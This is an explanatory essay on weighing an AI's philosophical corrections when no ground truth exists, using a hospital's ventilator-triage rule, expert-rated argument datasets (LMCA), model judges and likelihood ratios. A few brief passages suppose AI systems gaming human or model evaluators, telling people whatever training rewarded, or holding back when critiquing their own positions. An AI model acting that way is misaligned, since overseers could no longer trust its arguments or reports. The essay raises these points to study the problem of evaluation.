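# How to judge an AI's philosophical corrections when there is no ground truth

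## What a philosophical correction is and why it is hard to check

A philosophical correction is an AI's claim that its principal, the person or body whose instructions it acts on, is mistaken on a moral or philosophical question. Suppose a hospital committee preparing for a ventilator shortage asks an AI to draft a rule that gives the last ventilator to the patient expected to live longest after treatment. The AI replies that it is "80% sure" the rule wrongs disabled patients. The committee's members are informed and have thought about the question, and most of them disagree. The committee has to decide how much weight the reply deserves.

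If the AI had corrected the dose of a drug, the committee could have looked up the dose. Doses have a ground truth, an answer that people can establish independently of the judgment they are testing. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual when it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. Most ethical questions are conceptual in this sense, unlike the question of whether a chemical causes cancer. Many practical problems, including the ventilator rule, mix the two kinds of question. For example, a mathematician can prove that a set of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent, but no proof shows which requirements a voting system ought to meet.

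### Facts, inferences and contested premises

The AI may disagree with the committee about a fact, about an inference, or about a moral premise that informed people dispute. The committee can check facts and inferences in ordinary ways.

In a simulation of ventilator shortages, the triage protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, although many writers on triage assume that a hospital must choose between the two goals. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) ran the simulation for *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, using the records of 3,707 ventilator admissions in Rochester, New York. With one bed for every two patients, ranking patients by ten-year age bands saved about 29 more lives and 3,400 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery. New York's official guidelines, which ignore age, saved about 13 more lives and 416 more life-years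 than the lottery. The simulation assumes that every patient without a bed dies, and it takes life expectancy from published tables with an adjustment for other illnesses. Herington and colleagues released their data and code, so a reader who doubts these assumptions can change them and run the simulation again.

Checking a fact can still take some care. German law forbids doctors to take an intensive-care bed from one patient to give it to another with better chances, partly to prevent discrimination against people with disabilities. *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post (tertiary) triage methods* (Garber, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) compares a policy close to the law with one that allows doctors to reallocate beds. Simulated mortality among patients with disabilities or earlier illnesses was 42.9% under the law and 35.3% with reallocation. Among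 other patients it hardly differed. An AI could cite these numbers to tell the committee that protective rules cause more deaths among the people they are meant to protect. But only about one in ten of the simulated patients in that group had a disability, and the rest had heart disease, hypertension or diabetes. The simulation also counted deaths only among patients who held a bed, and Garber and colleagues note that patients from this group disproportionately lose their beds or never get one. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the sickest patients from the count, and a statistician could find out how much.

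The committee may also have reasoned badly from true beliefs. Suppose its members argue that the rule cannot disadvantage disabled patients because it counts only years and ignores quality of life. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) gives a counterexample. A hospital can treat one of two groups of ten patients. The first group includes one disabled patient and the second includes five. Treatment gives a patient without a disability 20 more years and a disabled patient 15. Counting years alone, the first group gains 9 × 20 + 1 × 15 = 195 years and the second gains 5 × 20 + 5 × 15 = 175, so the rule favors the group with fewer disabled patients. If the hospital also counts each year with a disability as 0.8 of a healthy year, the totals become 192 and 160, and the gap widens. The AI still could not conclude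 that the rule disadvantages every disabled patient, because counting only years does not disadvantage those whose disability does not shorten their lives.

Once the committee has fixed its facts and arithmetic, people who accept the same simulations and calculations can still dispute the premise that it wrongs people to give them lower priority because a disability shortens their lives. Nielsen defines discrimination neutrally, as treating some people worse than others because of their group membership, and leaves open when it is wrong. He argues that a shorter lifespan is a more defensible ground for lower priority than a lower quality of life. Critics of such rules call them double jeopardy, since a disability that already shortens a patient's life then also deprives the patient of the bed. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (2025) reports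 two further objections, that the disability often has nothing to do with the illness under treatment and that patients are not responsible for it. Frances Kamm, whose work Nielsen discusses, adds that a person who can have only half of some good may reasonably want that half as much as others want the whole. But a hospital that declines to count years of life will sometimes give up benefits it could have provided to someone else. A skeptic may also ask why length of life should count if quality does not, when a longer life is only more time in which to enjoy quality.

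A survey or a court ruling wouldn't settle the premise either. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020) asked members of the British public to choose between patients, and 74% would treat a patient without a disability ahead of one with a profound learning disability. In the other three disability scenarios, about as many people chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient. These figures show what people would do, but a majority can favor a rule that wrongs a minority, as the AI says this one does. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (2023), a review of American states' procedures, found that Alaska, Arkansas and Michigan give lower priority to some patients with severe underlying disease and a poor long-term prognosis. It warned that such criteria invite judgments about quality of life that violate civil rights protections. A court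 can decide whether a rule is lawful, but people would still disagree about whether it is fair.

The AI's "80% sure" combines its confidence in the facts, the inference and the premise. It might reflect 95% confidence in the facts, 99% in the inference and 85% in the premise, since 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.85 is about 0.80 if the argument needs all three. It could just as well reflect near certainty about the premise and serious doubt about the life tables. It would help the committee to ask for the separate figures, because it can check some of them and not others.

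### What "right" could mean

It is also unclear what would make the AI right about the premise. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think about them. If they are correct, there is a fact about whether the rule wrongs disabled patients, and the committee, the AI and every bioethicist could all be wrong about it. The committee would then have to verify that the AI's way of reaching moral conclusions reliably leads to true ones, but it has no independent list of moral facts to check those conclusions against.

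Other philosophers tie moral truth to what people would accept on reflection. On a simple version of this view, the rule is wrong if the committee's members would reject it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the best arguments and thinking carefully. A correction then resembles a prediction, and the committee can test part of it by spending a month on the question and seeing what its members conclude. But a month of meetings falls well short of the ideal conditions the theory describes. The theory must also specify whose reflection counts. If the committee's doctors and a group of disabled patients would still disagree after reflecting well, the correction could be right relative to one group and wrong relative to the other.

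Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard deny that moral sentences mainly serve to describe facts. On their view, people who say that the rule wrongs disabled patients are expressing disapproval of the rule, or a commitment to oppose rules like it. Many expressivists still call moral claims true, but they think this does little more than repeat the claim with emphasis. If they are right, the committee has no further moral fact to verify, and it is not obvious what being 80% sure would mean. The committee can still ask whether the disapproval depends on a false belief about the rule's effects, whether it fits the AI's verdicts on similar rules, and whether the members come to share it after thinking the matter through.

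The committee does not have to choose between these theories before it acts, and it would look for similar evidence whichever it accepted. The theories differ on what that evidence would establish. Suppose every member came to accept the correction after long and careful thought. On the reflective view, this comes close to showing that the correction is right. A realist would treat it as some evidence that the correction is right, and would want to know whether the same process had led equally thoughtful people into error before.

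### Extending concepts to new cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why AIs will have to deal with such questions. He describes much of philosophy as working out how a concept applies to cases that people do not normally consider. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then look at odd cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. If the definition conflicts with the intuition about a case, the philosopher has to revise one of them. The goal is reflective equilibrium, in which judgments about cases and general principles fit each other after revisions to both.

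Carlsmith compares this to a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system has to generalize to inputs unlike its training data. Similarly, people learned to use the word "wrong" largely in their dealings with each other, and the committee wants to apply it to a formula for ranking strangers by life expectancy. Carlsmith suspects that many questions about how to extend a concept, such as whether experimenting on pigs is morally acceptable, have no objectively correct answer. People may still care a great deal about which answer is chosen, because the method of extending the concept is in some sense theirs, even if they cannot spell it out. He therefore asks for AIs that do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in an absolute sense. He acknowledges that different humans might endorse different kinds.

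To do this well, an AI must be able to do the philosophy that humans would endorse (a capability) and must actually do it when asked (a disposition). Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default and regards the disposition as the main challenge. This matters to the committee because most tests of an AI's philosophical skill test capability. An AI that writes an excellent essay on disability and justice has shown that it knows how such arguments go, but it might still tell the committee something else, such as whatever its training rewarded most.

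Carlsmith also explains why ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects without easy tests. Nobody in 2026 can grade a forecast about 2040, but people can grade forecasts about next month, or forecasts from ten years ago, and so learn which forecasters and methods to trust. Engineers can check whether arguments for the safety of a new technology are reliable by trying similar arguments in cases where failure would do little harm. Ethics has no substitute test of this kind. People can observe how moral opinion changes and where it converges, but Carlsmith says that whether it converges on the right answer is a different question. If the hospital runs its rule for a year, it will learn how many patients lived and for how long, but not whether it wronged anyone.

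Carlsmith is fairly calm about this. People already get philosophical questions wrong all the time, in everyday judgments about honesty and perhaps in the largest political disputes, and society continues. An error is catastrophic for civilization only if it puts civilization permanently on the wrong path. Hard cases may also matter less than easy ones, since the features that make it doubtful whether a concept applies can reduce what is at stake. And an AI that is unsure can often ask. His main exceptions are manipulation, where asking can itself steer the answer, and decisions that later generations could not reverse, such as how to govern the settlement of space. By this standard the ventilator rule is a survivable error, since the hospital can repeal it next year. But repeal would come too late for a patient who died after losing the bed under it, so the committee may reasonably want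 a higher standard than the one Carlsmith applies to civilization.

### Wei Dai on plausibility and truth

Carlsmith thinks researchers can adapt many existing tools to the problem. They can collect examples of excellent human philosophy, train AIs on expert evaluations, and use scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI work that people could not reliably judge unaided. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, is much less confident. He doubts that anyone understands how philosophy makes progress well enough to know whether a tool has worked.

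Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works.) A new argument can always reopen a philosophical dispute, even though a proof can end a mathematical one, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would be enough. He compares the process to a computer that may change its output as often as it likes. The computer solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct, but nobody watching can tell whether the current output is final. Similarly, a committee that finds the AI's argument convincing today can't tell whether a later argument will change its conclusion.

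Wei Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose arguments, evaluate them, and change in ways that affect how they propose and evaluate later ones. A machine-learning system might imitate the evaluation fairly well, and engineers could then search for the arguments it scores highest. He sees no reason to be confident that this would go well, because training data on how people come up with new arguments is scarce and the changes inside the reasoner can't be observed. A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against people. Wei Dai answered that all of them might fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet recognized and so nobody would think to test.

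People who start out confused about philosophy can end up in incompatible traditions (analytic, continental or non-Western), depending on the path they took, and find their own tradition highly plausible. Judging by plausibility has therefore led people to conclusions that cannot all be true, and Wei Dai concludes that training an AI directly for plausibility gives little assurance of truth. He would prefer to have an independent reason to expect the AI to be competent, and to keep plausibility as a test for catching mistakes. One objection is that no such independent reason is available, because imitating human philosophers, rewarding consistent answers and asking experts to grade answers all depend at some stage on what seems right to somebody, as does a philosopher's own thinking. Wei Dai grants that other training methods have problems too, but even if the objection is right, a test loses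 much of its value once a system has been optimized to pass it.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) he compared philosophy with the badly drawn hands that image generators were then producing. Anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, so developers get quick feedback and can fix the fault. Bad philosophy is much harder to spot. In a comment under the essay he added that if AIs seemed to have improved at philosophy more than they had, more people might rely on them, and it could be hard to persuade those people to stop.

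In a comment of 30 January 2026 on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai applied these concerns to Carlsmith's proposal. He wrote that human evaluations are not safe against an AI that optimizes hard to satisfy them, and that scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far. He also questioned the goal of human-like philosophy, arguing that philosophers disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. An AI that reproduced it faithfully would reproduce the errors, and its developers would have to choose whose tradition to copy. This objection is strongest if philosophical questions have correct answers. If some of them don't, as Carlsmith suspects, traditions can disagree without any of them being wrong, but developers would still have to choose between them.

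Others doubt that philosophy is so unusual. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. If he is right, methods that make AIs good at other sciences have a better chance of carrying over. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) gives another reason for optimism: philosophy is mostly a priori, so an AI can work on it without waiting for laboratory results. But the lack of laboratory results also makes philosophical conclusions hard to check. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that people reason badly over long abstract chains unless reality corrects them, and recommended building companies and institutions to get that correction. Such experience may well improve a person's judgment, but it is less clear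 how a hospital could use it to decide whether life-years are a fair basis for giving out ventilators.

### The likelihood ratio

The committee cannot prove the correction right or wrong, but it can ask how far each piece of evidence should move it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the correction is right divided by its probability if the correction is wrong. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule:

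odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the committee starts with a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 0.4 that the AI is right. The odds are then 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. Evidence that is twice as likely if the correction is right as if it is wrong doubles the odds to 4/3, which is a credence of 4/7, or about 0.57. To reach the AI's own 80%, the committee would need odds of 4, so its combined evidence would have to be six times as likely if the correction is right. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the credence at 0.4, however impressive it looks.

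A persuasive argument supports an AI's correction only to the extent that the AI is more likely to produce such an argument when the correction is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it would produce one for 90% of its right corrections and an equally persuasive one for 75% of its wrong corrections. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the committee's credence rises from 0.4 to 0.44. In these terms, Wei Dai's worry about plausibility is that training raises the second percentage along with the first. Evidence is also weaker when it overlaps. Two items with a ratio of 2 each would together raise the credence from 0.4 to about 0.73 if they were independent given the truth about the correction, but two AIs that learned from the same books may make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement may add less support.

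Medical researchers can measure a blood test's likelihood ratio by counting how often it comes out positive in patients whose disease a biopsy has confirmed and in patients whom a biopsy has cleared. Nobody can sort past moral corrections into right and wrong ones this way. People can only argue for a ratio, by giving reasons why a mistaken correction would be unlikely to pass some test, or estimate it using an observable proxy for ground truth, such as expert opinion after discussion. An estimate based on expert opinion shows how well the evidence predicts that opinion, which may be wrong. The 0.4 and the ratios in this example are illustrations, not measured values.

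## Expert ratings of arguments

A committee that cannot tell whether a correction is right may still be able to tell how good the argument for it is. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this idea, having experts grade arguments about conceptual questions without answering the questions themselves. The experts' grades serve as a proxy for ground truth, and a model counts as a good judge of arguments if its grades are close to theirs.

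Cooper and colleagues admit that this approach is hard to justify in theory, but they point to how philosophers already work. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Context also helps in judging an argument. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, on which the best action is the one that does the most good in total. Bob could object that this conflicts with common intuitions about whether one may kill one person to save five, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity is harder to argue with. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice has said that her theory covers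 only finite cases.

### The seven ratings

Each item in the dataset pairs a position, which may be one sentence or a long essay, with a critique meant to refute it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
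| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a position rests on two independent considerations, each 50% likely to hold, and either is enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion is then 75% likely. A critique aimed at only one of the two has a centrality of about 1/3, because without that consideration the probability falls by a third, from 75% to 50%.

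In many other cases raters cannot separate centrality from strength. Suppose a critique says that a voting system fails an extremely important criterion, but the criterion is actually unimportant. One rater may decide that the critique attacks the whole case for the system but does it badly, and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may decide that it successfully shows a minor flaw, and give it low centrality and high strength. Both think the critique does little damage, and the products of their scores can match, since 1 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 1 are both 0.1. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product. A product of 0.25 means that someone who fully believed the position should drop to 75% after reading the critique. The overall score starts from this product, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

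Some of the instructions for raters would affect how they score the AI's correction of the ventilator rule. An appeal to authority earns no strength, so the AI would get no credit for saying that most bioethicists reject such rules. It would also get little credit for pointing out that the rule gives lower priority to people with shorter lives, because anyone who proposes to rank patients by life expectancy already knows this. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". The AI would have to say why the lower priority wrongs those patients, for instance by giving the double-jeopardy argument. When a position has more than one plausible reading, raters lean toward the one that is hardest to refute. If the committee's draft could refer either to survival over the next year or to survival over a lifetime, a critique that works only against the lifetime reading would score very low.

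### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is that we can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The premises are supposed to be purely descriptive, since one is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true.

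One critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone. Another critique opens with the same sentence but is about the other premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. That premise implies that Bertie ought to do whatever she thinks he ought to do, which is a normative claim. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

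Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. It correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but then wrote that it "smuggles in normative content". This rating was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

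The experts' judgment is well supported here, because anyone can check it by asking whether the premise could be true while the conclusion is false. The example is less useful for assessing a critique whose strength depends on a contested moral intuition. It does show how a capable judge can mistake a bad objection for a good one, since this one is short, clear and on topic.

### Scoring a model

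To score a model, Cooper and colleagues take pairs of critiques of the same position and check whether the model ranks them in the same order as the expert. They weight each mistake by the difference between the expert's two scores and call the result the weighted pairwise ranking error.

Suppose an expert gives three critiques of the ventilator rule overall scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model ranks the first two in the wrong order, and the penalty is the gap between the expert's scores, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It ranks the other two pairs correctly, so they add no penalty. Its error on this position is the average over the three pairs, (0.3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.1, and its final score is the average error over all positions. If it had misordered two critiques that the expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for that pair would have been only 0.02. This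 seems reasonable, because the expert could easily have ranked two such critiques the other way on another day.

In September 2025 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-5, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.173 for random guessing. A company's newer and larger models usually did better than its older and smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had thought they might not, since training a model to please users could make its judgment worse.

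They also compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that developers train models to do before answering. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, but most of the differences were small relative to the margins of error. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so the comparison tests only the additional trained thinking, not how much reasoning helps in general. Their best guess is that developers train this thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

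### How far the experts agree

A model's agreement with expert ratings would mean little if those ratings were mostly a matter of taste. To find out whether they were, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Two more people rated 43 and 23 of the critiques, respectively. At first, the raters couldn't see each other's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a consideration about the argument itself, never just because others disagreed.

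Disagreement between two sets of ratings is measured as a weighted average of the gaps between them, where 0 means the ratings are identical. The overall score gets half of the weight, and the product of strength and centrality gets a fifth. Before discussion, each rater's average disagreement with the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127. After discussion, it was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's disagreement with the group's final average was 0.169.

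This comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because the average includes each rater's own final scores but not GPT-5's. A fairer test uses the 209 critiques that Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated. Oesterheld's average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. The experts still agreed with each other clearly more than the model agreed with them, but the gap is smaller.

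Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. In the vast majority of cases, discussion brought every pair of raters to within 0.3 of each other. Three large disagreements remained:

- Raters read one text in different ways, and each found the other's reading implausible.
- A position held that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, since only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that the two are equally unfree. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.
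- A position proposed that the state should move households so that every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account.

In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This result matters most for judging corrections because, if it holds generally, a committee divided over the ventilator rule could still agree on whether the AI has made a good case against it. Members who favor the rule could not then dismiss a high rating as partisanship. But Cooper and colleagues report the result for a single critique, and these raters had spent hours talking to each other. A study that recruited raters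 because they disagreed, and compared their scores before any discussion, would be much stronger evidence.

The case about freedom is also closer to the ventilator dispute than most of the others, because much of the argument about the rule, including the double-jeopardy objection, depends on people's reactions to similar examples. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions often correlate with people's views on the conclusion, although they found this a much smaller source of disagreement than differences in interpretation.

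### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A test of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other makes up 20%, and a decision theory test makes up the other 20%. The decision theory test has 407 multiple-choice questions, and the research organization Epoch AI notes that these have objectively correct answers.

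A model would score 100 on LMCA only if it reproduced the experts' ratings exactly. Those ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them exactly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the disagreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85. They expect an ideal model to score 100, or very nearly, on the other two parts of the index. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

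On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of leveling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling about a year later. Models had already nearly reached the top of the decision-theory test, on which Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Fable 5 beats Anthropic's other models on many outside tests but not on this index, so general ability does not translate perfectly into conceptual judgment.

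For LMCA, the team now uses a different score from the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with the experts', but not whether they are too generous, so adding 0.2 to every rating would not change the score. This matters if a committee wants to know whether an objection is good enough to act on, but not if it only wants to know which of two objections is better.

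### When a model does the rating

Expert ratings are slow to produce. According to the earlier announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. A hospital that received many corrections would probably ask a second AI to rate them.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to build such a rater. Researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate critiques with a single digit from 0 to 9 that came close to the experts' ratings. On critiques it had not seen, the training closed about half the gap in ranking error between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also tested Opus 4.8 and the original Qwen with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to Qwen but lowered Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, so newer models may gain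 more from it than the 2025 models gained from thinking.

Most of the improvement came from learning to reject bad critiques. One set of test critiques included 100 that the expert had rated at 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model scored 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. These critiques may also have been unusually deceptive, because the team that built LMCA chose some of them because judge models had overrated them.

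A model could learn from this to distrust a certain style without learning anything about arguments. The researchers tested for this by rewording the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage, though they point out that a superficial cue could survive rewording. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear. The trained model did worse on them than the untrained one in two of the five rounds, although longer training helped in the one round where the researchers tried it. They also expect problems if anyone uses the judge to train another model, since that model could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Wei Dai's worry about plausibility therefore applies to machine judges as well as human readers.

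Even without such pressure, a model judge can be too lenient. Philosophical corrections often take the form of counterexamples, such as Nielsen's two groups of ten patients. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 ordinary concepts, such as friend and game, and then repair the definitions. Five people trained in philosophy, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of the counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% when acting as judge.

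For example, one objection to a definition of a game was that children play make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected this counterexample because they did not think such play is a game. Opus accepted it and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists, but the LMCA instructions would have given no credit for those citations.

The usual agreement statistics don't show this leniency. Drucker and Mahowald used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of experts, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each expert. By this measure, Opus agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, even though it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples.

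These figures are enough to estimate a likelihood ratio, with a single expert's verdict as the proxy for ground truth. Sixty counterexamples and five experts give 300 pairs of verdicts, which divide roughly as follows.

| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 84 | 12 |
| Expert rejects | 96 | 108 |

Opus accepted 84 of the 96 counterexamples that an expert accepted (88%) and 96 of the 204 that an expert rejected (47%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.9 for an acceptance and about 0.24 (12/96 divided by 108/204) for a rejection. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 0.4 chance that an expert would accept the AI's objection. Approval from a judge like this one should raise that to about 0.55, and disapproval should lower it to about 0.14, so disapproval is more informative. A later model may be stricter, and these counterexamples concerned everyday words,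 not medical ethics, so the committee would need its own figures. It could get them by having people rate a sample of the objections that its AI judge had already rated.

More rounds of criticism did not make up for weak judgment either. When Drucker and Mahowald ran a mixed group of models through 50 rounds of counterexample and repair, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. By Opus's own ratings, the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. A committee that keeps asking an AI to refine its rule could end up with a long list of exceptions that is no fairer than the first draft.

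### Whose judgment the ratings record

LMCA depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have only one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses part of the dataset to test other models and compares them with a single reference rater. A high score therefore largely shows that a model can predict how Cooper would rate a critique.

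The raters in the 52-critique test were a small group of colleagues and acquaintances, several of whom had helped to design the ratings. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. The low agreement in the Counterexample Game suggests the same, although those raters gave yes-or-no verdicts without discussion. The estimated ceiling of 85 accounts only for disagreement among the raters, so if they all share a mistake, a model that avoids it loses points. Outsiders cannot easily look for such mistakes because the dataset is available only on request.

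The choice of raters could matter a good deal in a dispute about disability. One position in LMCA is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. According to one critique, an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find this principle appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters could not always agree on how much to lower the critique's score for objections that the text doesn't mention. A rater who knows the philosophical literature may give the critique a lower score than a thoughtful doctor would, and it isn't obvious which of the two the hospital should follow.

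Style can also affect the raters. Raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess when a model had. Model-written critiques were mostly weak, and the long ones the team wrote were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by telling these kinds of text apart. A rater who has read hundreds of bad model-written critiques might also be too hard on a good one.

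Experts' standards may also shift over time. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymized philosophical responses. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognized its formal competence, but they also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see faults they had missed, or they may have raised their standards because a machine had met them. This small study cannot establish which, but either way, ratings from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable.

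### From a good objection to a right correction

Suppose the hospital solves these problems, and a varied group of careful raters gives the AI's double-jeopardy argument 0.6. Under the LMCA instructions, even a 0.5 should mean that the argument poses a significant problem for the rule and has no extremely obvious answer, so the committee ought to take it seriously. But the same raters might also give 0.6 to the best objection to the AI's own view, perhaps the one about benefits lost to other patients. If the question has an answer, the rule either wrongs disabled patients or does not, so at least one of these two good objections attacks a true claim.

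A bad argument does not show that a correction is wrong, either. Both critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument conclude that it fails to get from "is" to "ought", but the experts thought one critique worthless and the other nearly perfect. If the AI defends its correction badly, the committee loses a reason to believe the correction, but someone else may have a better reason.

The committee also can't work out from the ratings how far to change its credence. Raters imagine a reader who found the position convincing and had not yet thought of any objection, and they give full credit for points they already knew. The committee members have probably heard of double jeopardy, and their credence of 0.4 may already reflect it. If so, a rating of 0.6 should change that credence only to the extent that they had given the argument too little weight.

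The committee would learn more by asking the AI for its best critiques of both the rule and its own correction. It could have someone rewrite the two critiques in the same style, then give them to raters who disagree about the rule. If raters on both sides scored the critique of the rule at 0.7 and the critique of the correction at 0.2, that would be stronger evidence for the correction. This assumes the AI tried equally hard on both critiques, since an AI that held back when criticizing its own correction could produce the same scores.

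## Agreement among expert panels

The committee could ask experts whether the AI's conclusion is true, instead of asking them to rate its argument. Suppose it recruits nine specialists in medical ethics, shows them the ventilator rule and the AI's correction, and has each vote on whether the rule wrongs disabled patients. If seven say it does, the committee has to decide how much their votes should count.

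### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. Each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one, and the experts err independently of each other. A majority of nine is right if at least five members are right, which has a probability of

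Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of nine. The panel is right about 73% of the time, although each member is right only 60% of the time. A panel of three would be right 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

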